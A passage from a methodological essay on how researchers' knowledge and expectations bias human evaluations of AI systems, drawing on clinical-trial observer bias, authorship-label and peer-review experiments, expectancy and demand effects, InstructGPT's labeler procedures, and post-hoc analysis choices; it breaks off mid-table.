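The backflip result would probably hold for other people too, because a robot that flips is so much better than one that flails on the ground that taste hardly affects the comparison. But two robots that both land their flips may differ in little except style, and then taste could determine most of the score. This may have happened when OpenAI's team compared the elegance of two backflips.

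## Judges who know which result is theirs

A judge's taste can inflate a score even when they don't know which system produced an output. If they do know, they can also inflate it by giving their own system the benefit of the doubt. The best measurements of this observer bias come from medicine, where in some clinical trials two people assessed the same patients but only one knew who had received the new treatment.

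### Two assessors for the same patients

Noseworthy and colleagues' trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis is an often-cited example. Neurologists who knew what each patient had received found a significant benefit from plasma exchange, a procedure that replaces the liquid part of the blood, but blinded neurologists did not. The example is shaky because the difference between the two groups of neurologists appeared at only some points in the trial and for only one of the two experimental treatments.

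In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues searched for every randomised trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They obtained results for 21 trials with 4,391 patients.

Their measure, the ratio of odds ratios, divides the odds ratio from an unblinded assessor by the odds ratio from a blinded one. Suppose 100 patients get a new wound dressing and 100 get the usual one, and a blinded nurse finds 16 unhealed wounds in the first group and 20 in the second. The odds of failure are 16/84 (0.19) with the new dressing and 20/80 (0.25) with the old one, which gives an odds ratio of 0.76. Anything below 1 favours the new dressing. An unblinded nurse agrees about everyone except five patients on the new dressing, whose wounds she counts as healed.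 Her odds ratio is 11/89 divided by 20/80, or 0.49. The ratio of odds ratios is therefore about 0.65, although the two nurses disagree about only 2.5% of the patients.

The real trials were similar. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded assessments. So few patients can matter this much because a trial's result depends on the difference in the number of failures between the two groups, which is usually far smaller than the number of patients.

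The unblinded assessors were lenient towards the old treatment and more lenient towards the new one, which they hoped would work. They recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups (563 against 686) and 35% fewer in the groups that got the new treatment (421 against 649). A researcher who looks for bias by asking "was I unfair to the baseline?" could therefore honestly answer no and still have inflated the result.

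The same pattern makes the source of a baseline's score important. Researchers who grade both systems themselves are likely to be too generous to both, so some of the error cancels. None of it cancels if they grade only their own system and take the baseline's score from another team's paper.

In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients. This agreement is little reassurance, because they disagreed more often about patients on the new treatment (28%) than about the controls (16%), and such an imbalance can shift a result.

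The ratio also varied widely around the average, from 0.02 in one trial to 14.4 in another, where the unblinded assessors strongly favoured the *control*. That trial compared a pill for an eye infection with the same drug given intravenously. Hróbjartsson and colleagues thought the usual direction of bias had probably reversed, with assessors expecting more of the established version. Observer bias follows the assessor's expectations, so a team trying to show that a popular method is overrated could be biased against the method it is testing.

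A companion review in 2013 covered outcomes scored on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors reported a benefit averaging 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did. The blinded assessors had found an average benefit of 0.34, so the exaggeration was about 68%, with a margin of error from 14% to 230%. The percentage depends on how well the treatment works, since a bias of 0.23 adds 29% to a large benefit of 0.8 but more than doubles a small one of 0.2. The trial with the largest bias used a scale on which different observers normally agree very closely.

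An update with searches up to 2024 brought the total to 66 trials and 9,451 patients. Its main average is 0.71 (interval 0.55 to 0.92), based on the 43 trials (7,055 patients) with complete enough data. Adding estimates for the other 23 trials changed little. The exaggeration was larger in trials of non-drug treatments (0.62) and in industry-funded trials (0.57).

### Comparing one trial with another

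Most trials have only one kind of assessor, so researchers more often compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) did this for the MetaBLIND project, using 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. A meta-analysis pools the trials on one medical question, so they compared blinded with unblinded trials within each meta-analysis to keep the question the same, and then averaged the differences.

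The team found no effect of unblinded assessment on subjective outcomes. Across 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18. For the most subjective outcomes it was 1.10, the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, though the interval was very wide. The team had expected a different result and called this one surprising. Hróbjartsson was the last-named author, so the result did not come from a rival group.

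In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled 47 earlier studies of blinding, including MetaBLIND. They found that trials with unblinded assessors overestimated benefits, in comparisons both within and between trials.

| Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Within trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
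| Within trials, update to 2024 | 43 | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) |
| Within trials, Pitre and colleagues | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Between trials, Pitre and colleagues | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Between trials, Moustgaard and colleagues | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Pitre and colleagues found only one estimate for assessor blinding that adjusted for other differences between blinded and unblinded trials, a ratio of 1.04 from 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials. Those are MetaBLIND's numbers, so this is not a second failure to find bias. They rated the certainty of this estimate as very low, that of the between-trial average as low, and that of the within-trial average as moderate.

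A year later, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) combined 41 such studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They estimated the ratio for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes at 0.69 (interval 0.51 to 0.93) and were more confident, rating the evidence as high certainty.

The two kinds of comparison can disagree because they hold different things constant. As *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) describes, a within-trial comparison matches two verdicts on the same patients, whereas a between-trial comparison matches trials that address the same medical question but may still differ in their patients, doses, length and general care.

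Such differences can create an apparent bias or hide a real one. Suppose unblinded assessors exaggerate by the update's factor of 0.71, but the unblinded trials also enrolled a broader mix of patients, whom the treatment helps less, so that the true odds ratio is 0.70 in those trials and 0.50 in the blinded ones. The unblinded trials would then report 0.70 × 0.71, or about 0.50, the same as the blinded trials, and the comparison would find no bias. Moustgaard and colleagues raise this possibility, although they think sloppiness in unblinded trials would more often make the bias look too large.

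The MetaBLIND paper gives other reasons why the study could have missed a difference between blinded and unblinded trials. Trial reports often describe blinding badly, and putting trials in the wrong group pulls the ratio towards 1, which means no difference. Assessors who work out the treatment despite the blinding also pull it towards 1. Specialists who write meta-analyses may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results already agree, which would leave the largest differences out of the sample.

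Within-trial comparisons avoid most of this but have other weaknesses. Few trials use two assessors, and those that do may not be typical. The two assessors can also differ in ways besides blinding. In a trial of a filler for facial folds, the unblinded clinician looked at the patient's face while the blinded evaluators looked at photographs. All 21 trials in the 2012 review had at least one such problem, though the problems didn't clearly affect the results.

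A ratio of 0.9 lies inside every interval in the table, so the findings conflict less than they appear to. They are all consistent with a modest average bias, but also with a large bias in some settings and little or none in others.

The within-trial figures are more relevant to preference learning because they estimate how far a verdict moves when the judge knows which result to hope for. The between-trial figures estimate how far published results differ in practice. Comparing AI papers judged by their authors with AI papers judged by outsiders would have the same problem as MetaBLIND, because the two groups would also differ in methods, tasks and budgets.

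### Telling readers who wrote a text

Assessing wounds and tumours is very different from judging chatbot answers. Closer evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told readers, truly or falsely, that a text came from a person or from an AI.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) drew on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a bus ride in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write a competing version of each. 556 people each compared five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the named style, much as a rater picks the better of two outputs. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw true labels and some saw swapped labels.

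| Labels | Share choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Without labels, readers slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. The preference disappeared with true labels and grew when GPT-4's work was labeled as Queneau's. Compared with no labels, true labels multiplied the odds of readers preferring the human passages by about 1.35, and swapped labels multiplied the odds for the AI passages by about 1.29. The update's ratio of 0.71 implies a factor of 1/0.71, or 1.41. These factors are close for two fields with so little in common, though some of that is surely luck.

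Some of the effect may be due to prestige, because the human label named a celebrated author and the AI label named a product. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels only on language models acting as judges, which had an even stronger bias towards passages labelled as human.

A label can lower a text's rating even when the text is better. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice. Researchers told 255 that it came from an AI and 245 that it came from a person, regardless of its real source. On average, the readers rated the quality of AI-written advice at 4.05 and human-written advice at 3.46. But they rated advice labelled as AI at 3.60 and advice labelled as human at 3.91, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The AI label could therefore cancel out about half of the AI's advantage.

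*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered study, found no statistically significant effect from labelling short stories as written by a human or an AI. Readers gave average scores of 4.72 to stories with a human label, 4.52 to those with an AI label and 4.37 to those with no label. The researchers had predicted that unlabelled stories would score in the middle, but they scored lowest. With only about 85 readers in each group, the margin of error on the gap between the human and AI labels was roughly 0.4 points. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on advice, which would be about 0.37 points on this scale.

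The wider literature is mixed too. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) lists experiments in which an AI label lowered people's opinion of a text and others in which it made no significant difference. The paper suggests that the disagreement may be partly due to the use of volunteers who sign up for online studies. Its own experiment used a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an AI label on an article. The label made the article seem less accurate.

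People also form beliefs about the source when nobody tells them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether pictures in a set of 50 came from a person or an AI, and then named a favourite. Of the 9,152 who had guessed about their own favourite, 76.6% thought a person had made it, compared with 54.6% of people in general for the same pictures. The gap was similar for favourites that an AI had made.

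This may be because people enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or because they like it first and then conclude that a machine couldn't have made it. Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations with this data. They found the same pattern in a poetry experiment, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, so the pattern can't be due only to people picking a favourite after making all their guesses.

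An author who judges two unlabelled outputs may assume that the better one came from their own system. This wouldn't bias the verdict if they guessed after judging. But if they recognise a familiar turn of phrase, guess that the output is theirs, and then look for its merits, removing the system's name does little to prevent bias.

The experiments show that a belief about where a text came from can change a reader's judgment of the same text. But these readers had no connection to the texts, and their bias came from a general opinion of machines, whereas in most preference-learning studies a machine wrote both outputs. The experiments don't measure how readers judge when they built one of the two models being compared.

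### Telling reviewers who wrote a paper

Scientists reviewing papers are closer to the case in question, since they are experts and judging is part of their job. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each submission went to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company.

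*Nobel and novice* (Huber et al., 2022) went further and used a single manuscript, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. The team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it for a finance journal, and 534 did. When reviewers saw only Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only Smith's. Smith's name cut the odds of a recommendation to reject to about a third of those for the anonymous version.

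That effect is far larger than any the AI labels produced. One reason may be that an economics paper is harder to judge than a passage about a bus, so reviewers rely more on whatever else they know. Another is that an author's record is evidence of a paper's quality, so a reviewer who can't follow every step of a proof may reasonably trust a laureate to have got it right.

Researchers who judge their own systems can make the same defence. They know how the new method works and have good reasons to expect better outputs from it, so when two answers look about equal, it seems sensible to lean towards the new one. This may even make their private opinions more accurate. But the evaluation is supposed to test those reasons. If the reasons also decide the close calls, even judges who are neither vain nor careless end up counting the hypothesis as part of the evidence for it.

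Unlike authors, reviewers gain nothing if the paper succeeds, and a reviewer in computer science may even be competing with the famous author for space in the programme. Authors want their system to win, and the peer-review experiments don't estimate how much that adds to the bias.

### From odds ratios to win rates

A rough conversion gives an idea of what the clinical bias would do to a win rate. Suppose raters mark each output as a pass or a fail. System A passes with probability p and system B with probability q. Now pair their outputs at random and keep only the pairs in which one passes and the other fails. The odds that A's output is the one that passes are

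$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

This is the odds ratio that doctors use, turned round to count successes instead of failures. A win rate w without ties therefore corresponds to an odds ratio of w / (1 − w), and a ratio of odds ratios of 0.71 changes it to

$$\frac{w'}{1-w'} = \frac{1}{0.71} \times \frac{w}{1-w}$$

where w′ is the win rate that a judge with this bias would record. If the systems are really equal, w is 50% and the odds are 1. The bias raises them to 1.41, which is a win rate of about 58%. A true win rate of 60% has odds of 1.5, which rise to 2.11, or about 68%. The last column below uses the two ends of the update's interval, 0.92 and 0.55.

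| Win rate with a blinded judge | With the average bias (0.71) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 52% to 65% |
| 60% | 68% | 62% to 73% |
| 70% | 77% | 72% to 81% |
| 90% | 93% | 91% to 94% |

In the Bradley-Terry model, the bias is the same as adding 0.34 to the score of every output from the judge's own system. On a 252-task test like the one in the Self-Instruct study, changing about 21 verdicts would turn a tie into a 58% win rate, and that is few enough that a judge could have a reasonable justification for each.

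The conversion assumes that an AI researcher is as biased as the average unblinded assessor in these trials, and that the bias multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the true win rate. It also leaves out ties. If each system passes half the time under blind grading and the bias multiplies A's odds of passing by 1.41, half of all pairs still end in a tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 54% instead of 58%. If the real average ratio is the 0.9 that fits all the medical studies, a true win rate of 50% becomes 53%, while on MetaBLIND's central estimate it stays at 50%.

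The true figure for self-judged preference studies could well be larger. The medical average includes assessors who had no particular hopes for the treatment, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues expected considerably greater bias among those with strong predispositions. An author who has spent a year on a method has such a predisposition. The nearest medical counterpart to a company that judges its own product may be the industry-funded trials, whose ratio of 0.57 would turn a 50% preference into 64%. Judging helpfulness or elegance is also more subjective than judging whether a wound has healed. In the 2012 review, the average ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

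There are also reasons to expect a smaller bias. Neither the 2012 review nor the update found that unblinded assessors with more involvement in a trial were more biased. This counts against the idea that authors must be the worst judges, but the measure of involvement was crude, a score from 1 to 5 that the reviewers assigned from written descriptions of each trial. Authors who know about observer bias may correct for it, and some may overcorrect and mark their own system down. Many outputs are also easy to tell apart, such as a backflip and a fall, which leaves less room for bias.

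When authors judged blind, as in Self-Instruct and the maze-robot trials, the conversion applies only to the extent that they could guess which outputs were theirs. It applies more directly to OpenAI's unblinded comparison of two backflips.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct a published result, because neither the size nor the direction of the bias in a single trial is predictable. The average does show that narrow wins are the most exposed. Correcting for it would reduce a self-judged win rate of 58% to a tie, but one of 90% only to 86%. An unblinded author who reports that a new model beats the old one 58% of the time could therefore have got that number from two equally good models.

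## How researchers' expectations reach hired raters

Researchers who grade their own system may favor it. Hiring raters with no stake in the result may not remove this bias, because the raters have to learn from the researchers what a good output is and may also learn what the researchers hope for. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how one person's expectations can change what another person does. Their evidence is more mixed than its reputation suggests, but it helps show which parts of a labeling project carry the most risk.

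### Clever Hans, rats and schoolchildren

In the early 1900s, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer sums by tapping his hoof. In one test by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, Hans had to tap out the number on a card. He was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when the questioner had not. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the count reached the right number, which Hans took as his cue to stop. The questioners didn't know they were doing this, and Pfungst kept doing it even after he knew.

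Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was rewarded with a carrot for stopping at the right moment. He had no interest in whether horses can do arithmetic, but his questioners' expectations still influenced the result. The same could happen with raters who are paid by the people whose work they judge, even if the raters don't care about the result.

In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode reported an experiment in which 12 students each trained five rats in a simple maze. The researchers told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. All the rats were ordinary laboratory animals, divided at random. Over five days, the supposedly bright rats made about 50% more correct choices than the supposedly dull ones. Students who thought their rats were bright also said they had handled them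 more, and more gently.

Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson then tested the idea in a California primary school, in a study published in 1968. They gave the pupils an intelligence test and told the teachers that it had identified about a fifth of the pupils as likely to make unusual progress that year. In fact, they had chosen these children at random. By the end of the year, the named children had gained just over 12 IQ points and their classmates just over 8, a gap that chance would produce about 2 times in 100. The advantage was largest in the first two grades, which contained only 19 of the named children.

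Ten years later, Rosenthal and Rubin summarised 345 experiments in eight areas, from reaction times and inkblot tests to everyday life. Harris and Rosenthal report in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research* that the average effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.33. If experimenters expected half of their subjects to score high and half to score low, an effect of that size would put about two-thirds of the first group in the top half of the scores, compared with about one-third of the second.

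Harris and Rosenthal thought that new fields were especially prone to expectancy effects, because the first studies of a technique usually come from its creators or supporters, who expect it to work. Most preference-learning papers fit that description, as does the early research on those effects, much of which came from Rosenthal and his students.

### What the critics found

Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed 31 of the experiments in 1968 and concluded that most had not clearly shown an effect. Where there seemed to be one, they thought the student experimenters might have misjudged, misrecorded or invented the responses, which could happen without any change in the subjects' behavior. The rat experiment is open to this objection because the students who knew what to expect also recorded the results.

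The psychologist Robert Thorndike considered the classroom study's findings worthless. He pointed out that one ordinary class had an average reasoning score in the range of mental disability, so the test evidently did not work for those children.

Later experiments suggested that the effect depends on how much teachers already know. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments and found that the false information had less effect the better teachers knew their pupils when they received it, and almost none once they had known them for two weeks. This makes sense if people rely on a stranger's hint mainly when they have little other information. A new labeler with an unfamiliar task would then rely on such hints much more than an experienced editor who judges summaries.

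In 2005, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of classroom research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur, but that they are usually small, tend to fade and change the outcome for perhaps 5 to 10% of pupils. Teachers' expectations often match later results because the teachers judged their pupils correctly. Similarly, if researchers expect their new model to win and hired raters then prefer it, the researchers may have judged the model correctly rather than influenced the raters.

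The critics showed that 0.33 is a poor guide to how large an expectancy effect would be in a new setting. They also showed that some of the evidence left it unclear whether the subjects or the records had changed, but they did not show that expectancy effects don't exist.

### Changed behaviour and changed records

To tell whether an experimenter's expectations changed what subjects did or only what the experimenter wrote down, an experiment has to measure the two separately. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, did this when they tried to repeat a famous study. In the original, an assistant with a stopwatch recorded that students walked more slowly down a corridor after doing a puzzle containing words about old age. Doyen and colleagues timed the students with hidden infrared sensors and kept the experimenters from knowing which puzzle each student had done. The effect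 disappeared. Across 120 students, the walk took an average of 6.27 seconds after the old-age puzzle and 6.39 seconds after a neutral one.

The team then recruited ten students as experimenters and, in an hour-long briefing, persuaded five that the old-age words would slow people down and the other five that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter's first participant was secretly working for the team and behaved as that experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters could now see which puzzle each participant had done. They also timed the walks by stopwatch, because the team had told them that the sensors were unreliable.

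| Experimenters expected | Timing | Old-age words | Neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s | +0.52 s |
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s | +0.43 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s | −0.63 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s | +0.06 s |

The stopwatch times matched the experimenters' expectations in both groups, but for different reasons. Participants did walk more slowly when experimenters expected them to, which accounts for 0.43 seconds of the 0.52-second effect. When experimenters expected them to walk faster, participants' behaviour hardly changed, and the apparent effect came from how the experimenters used their stopwatches.

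The experiment was small, with 50 participants. The analysis treated their walks as independent after a check found little similarity among participants who had the same experimenter, but with only five participants per experimenter, the check could easily have missed a real similarity. Expectation alone was not enough, since participants did not speed up for the experimenters who expected them to. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the experimenters' beliefs had both played a part.

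Preference learning has no equivalent of the infrared sensor, because a rater's judgement is both the behaviour a researcher might influence and the record of that behaviour.

### How far people go to please a researcher

In 1962, Martin Orne argued that people in experiments often want to be "good subjects", so they look for cues to what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. He called these cues demand characteristics. Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, point out that running an experiment on a computer doesn't remove these cues, because participants can still work out its purpose from what they see on the screen. Hired raters usually work online, so they don't see the researcher, but they can still pick up cues from the instructions they read.

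The best measurements of how much such cues matter come from economics. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, tested the effect of deliberate hints in 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or working for pay, with about 19,000 online participants. In the weak version, the researchers said that they expected participants to do more, or less, than they normally would. People given opposite hints differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. In the strong version, the researchers said that participants would be doing them a favour by doing more, or less. The average difference rose to 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks.

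Other evidence is also mixed. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found that explicit cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) told some of its 2,254 participants the hypothesis. They believed it, but their behaviour, judgements and attitudes did not change. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

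A small shift in raters' preferences can matter when two systems are close. Suppose the systems are equally good, and a rater's preference between them varies from pair to pair along a normal curve. A cue that shifts this preference by 0.21 standard deviations towards one system would raise that system's win rate from 50% to 58%. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations, which is half the gap produced by asking for a favour, would raise it to 62%.

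These figures depend on raters being able to tell which output the researchers want to win. If the outputs carry no names and look alike, a rater who has heard that the new model is expected to do better can't act on that expectation. Cues about style can affect ratings even when the rater can't identify the model. For example, a rater who has picked up that the researchers like careful, qualified answers can favour a new model that gives more of them without knowing that the model exists.

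Hired labelers may also respond more strongly to a researcher's expectations than people who fill in a short online survey. They may work for the same team for months, and the team can dismiss them. In many of the economics tasks, participants had to give up money or work harder to please the researcher, whereas a labeler loses nothing by choosing answer A over answer B. But labelers know that their job is to judge, and many would be suspicious of a hint about which system should win. None of these studies measured how such a hint affects people who compare AI outputs for a living.

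### How OpenAI chose and trained InstructGPT's labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes OpenAI's procedure in enough detail to see where the researchers' views could enter.

In screening tests, applicants flagged text that might be sensitive, such as violent or political passages, and ranked model answers by quality. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and measured how often each applicant agreed with them. Applicants also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers removed identifying details before choosing whom to hire. They had no strict pass mark, but aimed for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a score of 6 for the written responses.

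Screening applicants by how often they agree with the researchers is a sensible way to find careful people, but it can also select for people who share the researchers' taste. Suppose half of all applicants share the researchers' liking for cautious answers and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other half agree on 70%. If applicants must agree on at least 75% of 50 test comparisons, about 81% of the first group would pass and 22% of the second. Nearly four in five of the people hired would then like cautious answers, even though nobody had asked applicants about that preference.

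InstructGPT's results give some reassurance on this point. The held-out raters, who had skipped the screening, liked the model about as much as the training labelers did. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers, so the screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually like-minded group. But held-out raters still need instructions, and if those come from the same researchers, comparing the two groups can't show how the instructions affected the ratings.

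After selection, labelers went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions for each task, and had access to a shared chat room. Chat is useful because no document can cover every case, but it is also the hardest route for outsiders to inspect. A researcher's answer about an edge case becomes a rule for every labeler who reads it, and that researcher may have just been looking at the new model's outputs. The researchers also revised the written instructions during the project, as they fixed confusing passages and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. Such changes are often improvements, but they let the researchers' reactions to early outputs shape later labels.

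InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions that had a clear answer. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several factors that might matter, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. The researchers suspected that this habit came partly from their own instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty. Labelers may have rewarded answers that hedged, and the reward model then learned to do the same. Raters who followed that instruction in an evaluation might also count this fault as a merit and so raise the model's win rate.

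During training, the InstructGPT researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations they asked for truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. If anything, this made the test harder for the model, which had been trained to put helpfulness first. The researchers also called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the resulting model.

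### What worked examples do to the data

Instructions often include worked examples, and people may copy more from an example than its author intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied this in 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same pattern, such as opening with "How long", and about 61% of the questions the workers then wrote followed it too. In some datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. In Quoref, for example, about 36% of the examples asked for a name in much the same words, compared with about 59% of the workers' questions.

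This could mean that the examples were typical of the task. To find out, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions using the instructions for two of the datasets, with or without the examples. Of the questions about the length of events, 68% began with "how long" when the students saw the examples, compared with 38% when they didn't. For Quoref's pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. Ten people is a small sample, but both differences are large and in the direction we would expect if the students copied the examples.

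Copying also affected the test results. Workers had written the training and test questions from the same examples, so a model could score higher by learning the pattern. After training on all the data, smaller models scored an average of 7% lower on test questions that lacked the pattern, and larger ones about 3% lower. Parmar and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks often overstated how well models could do the task in general. Preference learning could produce similarly inflated scores if the labelers who train a system and the raters who judge it learn from the same examples.

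The percentages don't carry over to preference labels, because writing a question from scratch invites copying in a way that choosing between two answers does not. But examples in preference learning are more revealing, because each one shows which output the researchers preferred. Ziegler and colleagues gave their workers up to about 100 such comparisons per task. If the preferred output was the longer one in 80 of them, a worker could reasonably conclude that the researchers liked length, even if the researchers had chosen those outputs for their accuracy. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random sample from a large, varied pool of examples, so that an accidental pattern in a few examples doesn't spread through the whole dataset.

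### When an instruction favours one system

Researchers could fairly object that instructions exist to pass on their standard. Raters can't judge a summary without knowing whether it should be short, and a team that wants truthful answers has to say so. A rater who applies the researchers' standard is doing the job properly, and the ratings are good evidence of whether the system meets that standard.

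The standard becomes a problem when it also determines which of two systems wins. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers from systems A and B. A's answer is both more helpful and more truthful in 30 pairs, and B's is both in another 30. In the remaining 40, A's answer is more helpful and B's is more truthful. A wins 70% of the comparisons if the researchers tell raters to put helpfulness first, but 30% if they tell them to put truthfulness first. The researchers' instructions therefore determine the winner even if the raters are independent, careful and blind to the source of every answer.

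Rater instructions can reasonably put helpfulness first for a brainstorming tool and rank it lower for a medical advice tool. The ranking should come from the needs of the people who will use the system, not from knowledge of what each system being compared does well. A team can test itself by asking whether it would have written the same instructions if the systems' strengths had been swapped. Its answer is more believable if it wrote the instructions before seeing the outputs.

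The wording of the instructions can also favor the new model. If raters are told that "the answer should mention its uncertainty" and only the new model has learned to do this, it has an advantage over a baseline that is just as accurate. The instruction "the answer should not leave the reader with a false belief" instead describes a result that any system could achieve in its own way.

Fair rating instructions can still favor one system if only that system was trained to follow them. OpenAI's labelers compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public collections of language tasks. They preferred InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with the version trained on FLAN and 79% with the version trained on T0. Those collections contain many tasks that a program can score, such as classification, and their creators didn't design them around OpenAI's standard. The result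 supports the InstructGPT paper's claim that public datasets don't reflect how OpenAI's customers use language models. It is much weaker evidence that InstructGPT's training method is better, because the data and the standard also differed.

Readers can look for such problems only if researchers publish what they told their raters. The InstructGPT paper prints a long excerpt from its final evaluation instructions, including how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. Chalkidis found that nearly all AI developers name these three goals but rarely specify which should take priority when they conflict. In the example above, that priority decided 40 of the 100 pairs.

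A team could also adapt de Quidt and colleagues' method to measure how much its raters respond to cues. It would tell some raters that it expects longer answers to do better, tell others that it expects shorter ones to, and compare the new model's win rates in the two groups. If the model wins in both, the raters' wish to please the researchers about length is unlikely to explain its lead. When de Quidt and colleagues allowed for the strongest hints in their own experiments, they still found that higher pay made people work harder.

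## Choices made after seeing results, and what preregistration changes

A team that hires outside raters and gives them fair instructions can still overstate its result, because it can decide what to report after the ratings come in. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices in running, analysing and reporting a study that a researcher can make after seeing results. Each choice may be sensible on its own, and most leave no trace in the published paper.

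### Choices during a preference-learning run

Someone who labels clips during training can see the system improve and stop when it looks good. If they then report how many labels the method needed, the number partly reflects stopping at a lucky moment. They can also go back and correct labels that look like mistakes. Corrections are useful, but people look harder for mistakes after a bad run than after a good one.

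Labelers and raters also have to decide which pairs to skip, as Kim and colleagues did with their maze robots. Suppose a new system wins 100 of 200 comparisons against an old one, and the researcher sets aside 20 of its narrow defeats as too close to call. Its win rate rises from 50% to 56%. Raters who don't know which system is which can't skip pairs selectively, but an analyst who sees the names could still remove pairs selectively afterward.

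The team can make more choices after training. It can pick among seeds (the random numbers that make otherwise identical runs differ) and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It can also change the test prompts, compare the system with a weaker baseline, or reword the instructions to a model judge. Three seeds, four checkpoints and two judge prompts already give 24 results to choose from.

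### What picking the best result adds

Suppose a team trains ten variants that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and measures each on 200 comparisons. The true win rate is 50%, but chance moves each measured rate up or down with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

If a researcher tests ten variants, none of which is an improvement, their measured win rates will still vary around 50%. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, the best variant's measured win rate will therefore be about 50 + 1.54 × 3.5, or 55.4%.

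| Equally good variants tried | Expected best win rate, 200 comparisons each | Expected best win rate, 1,000 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
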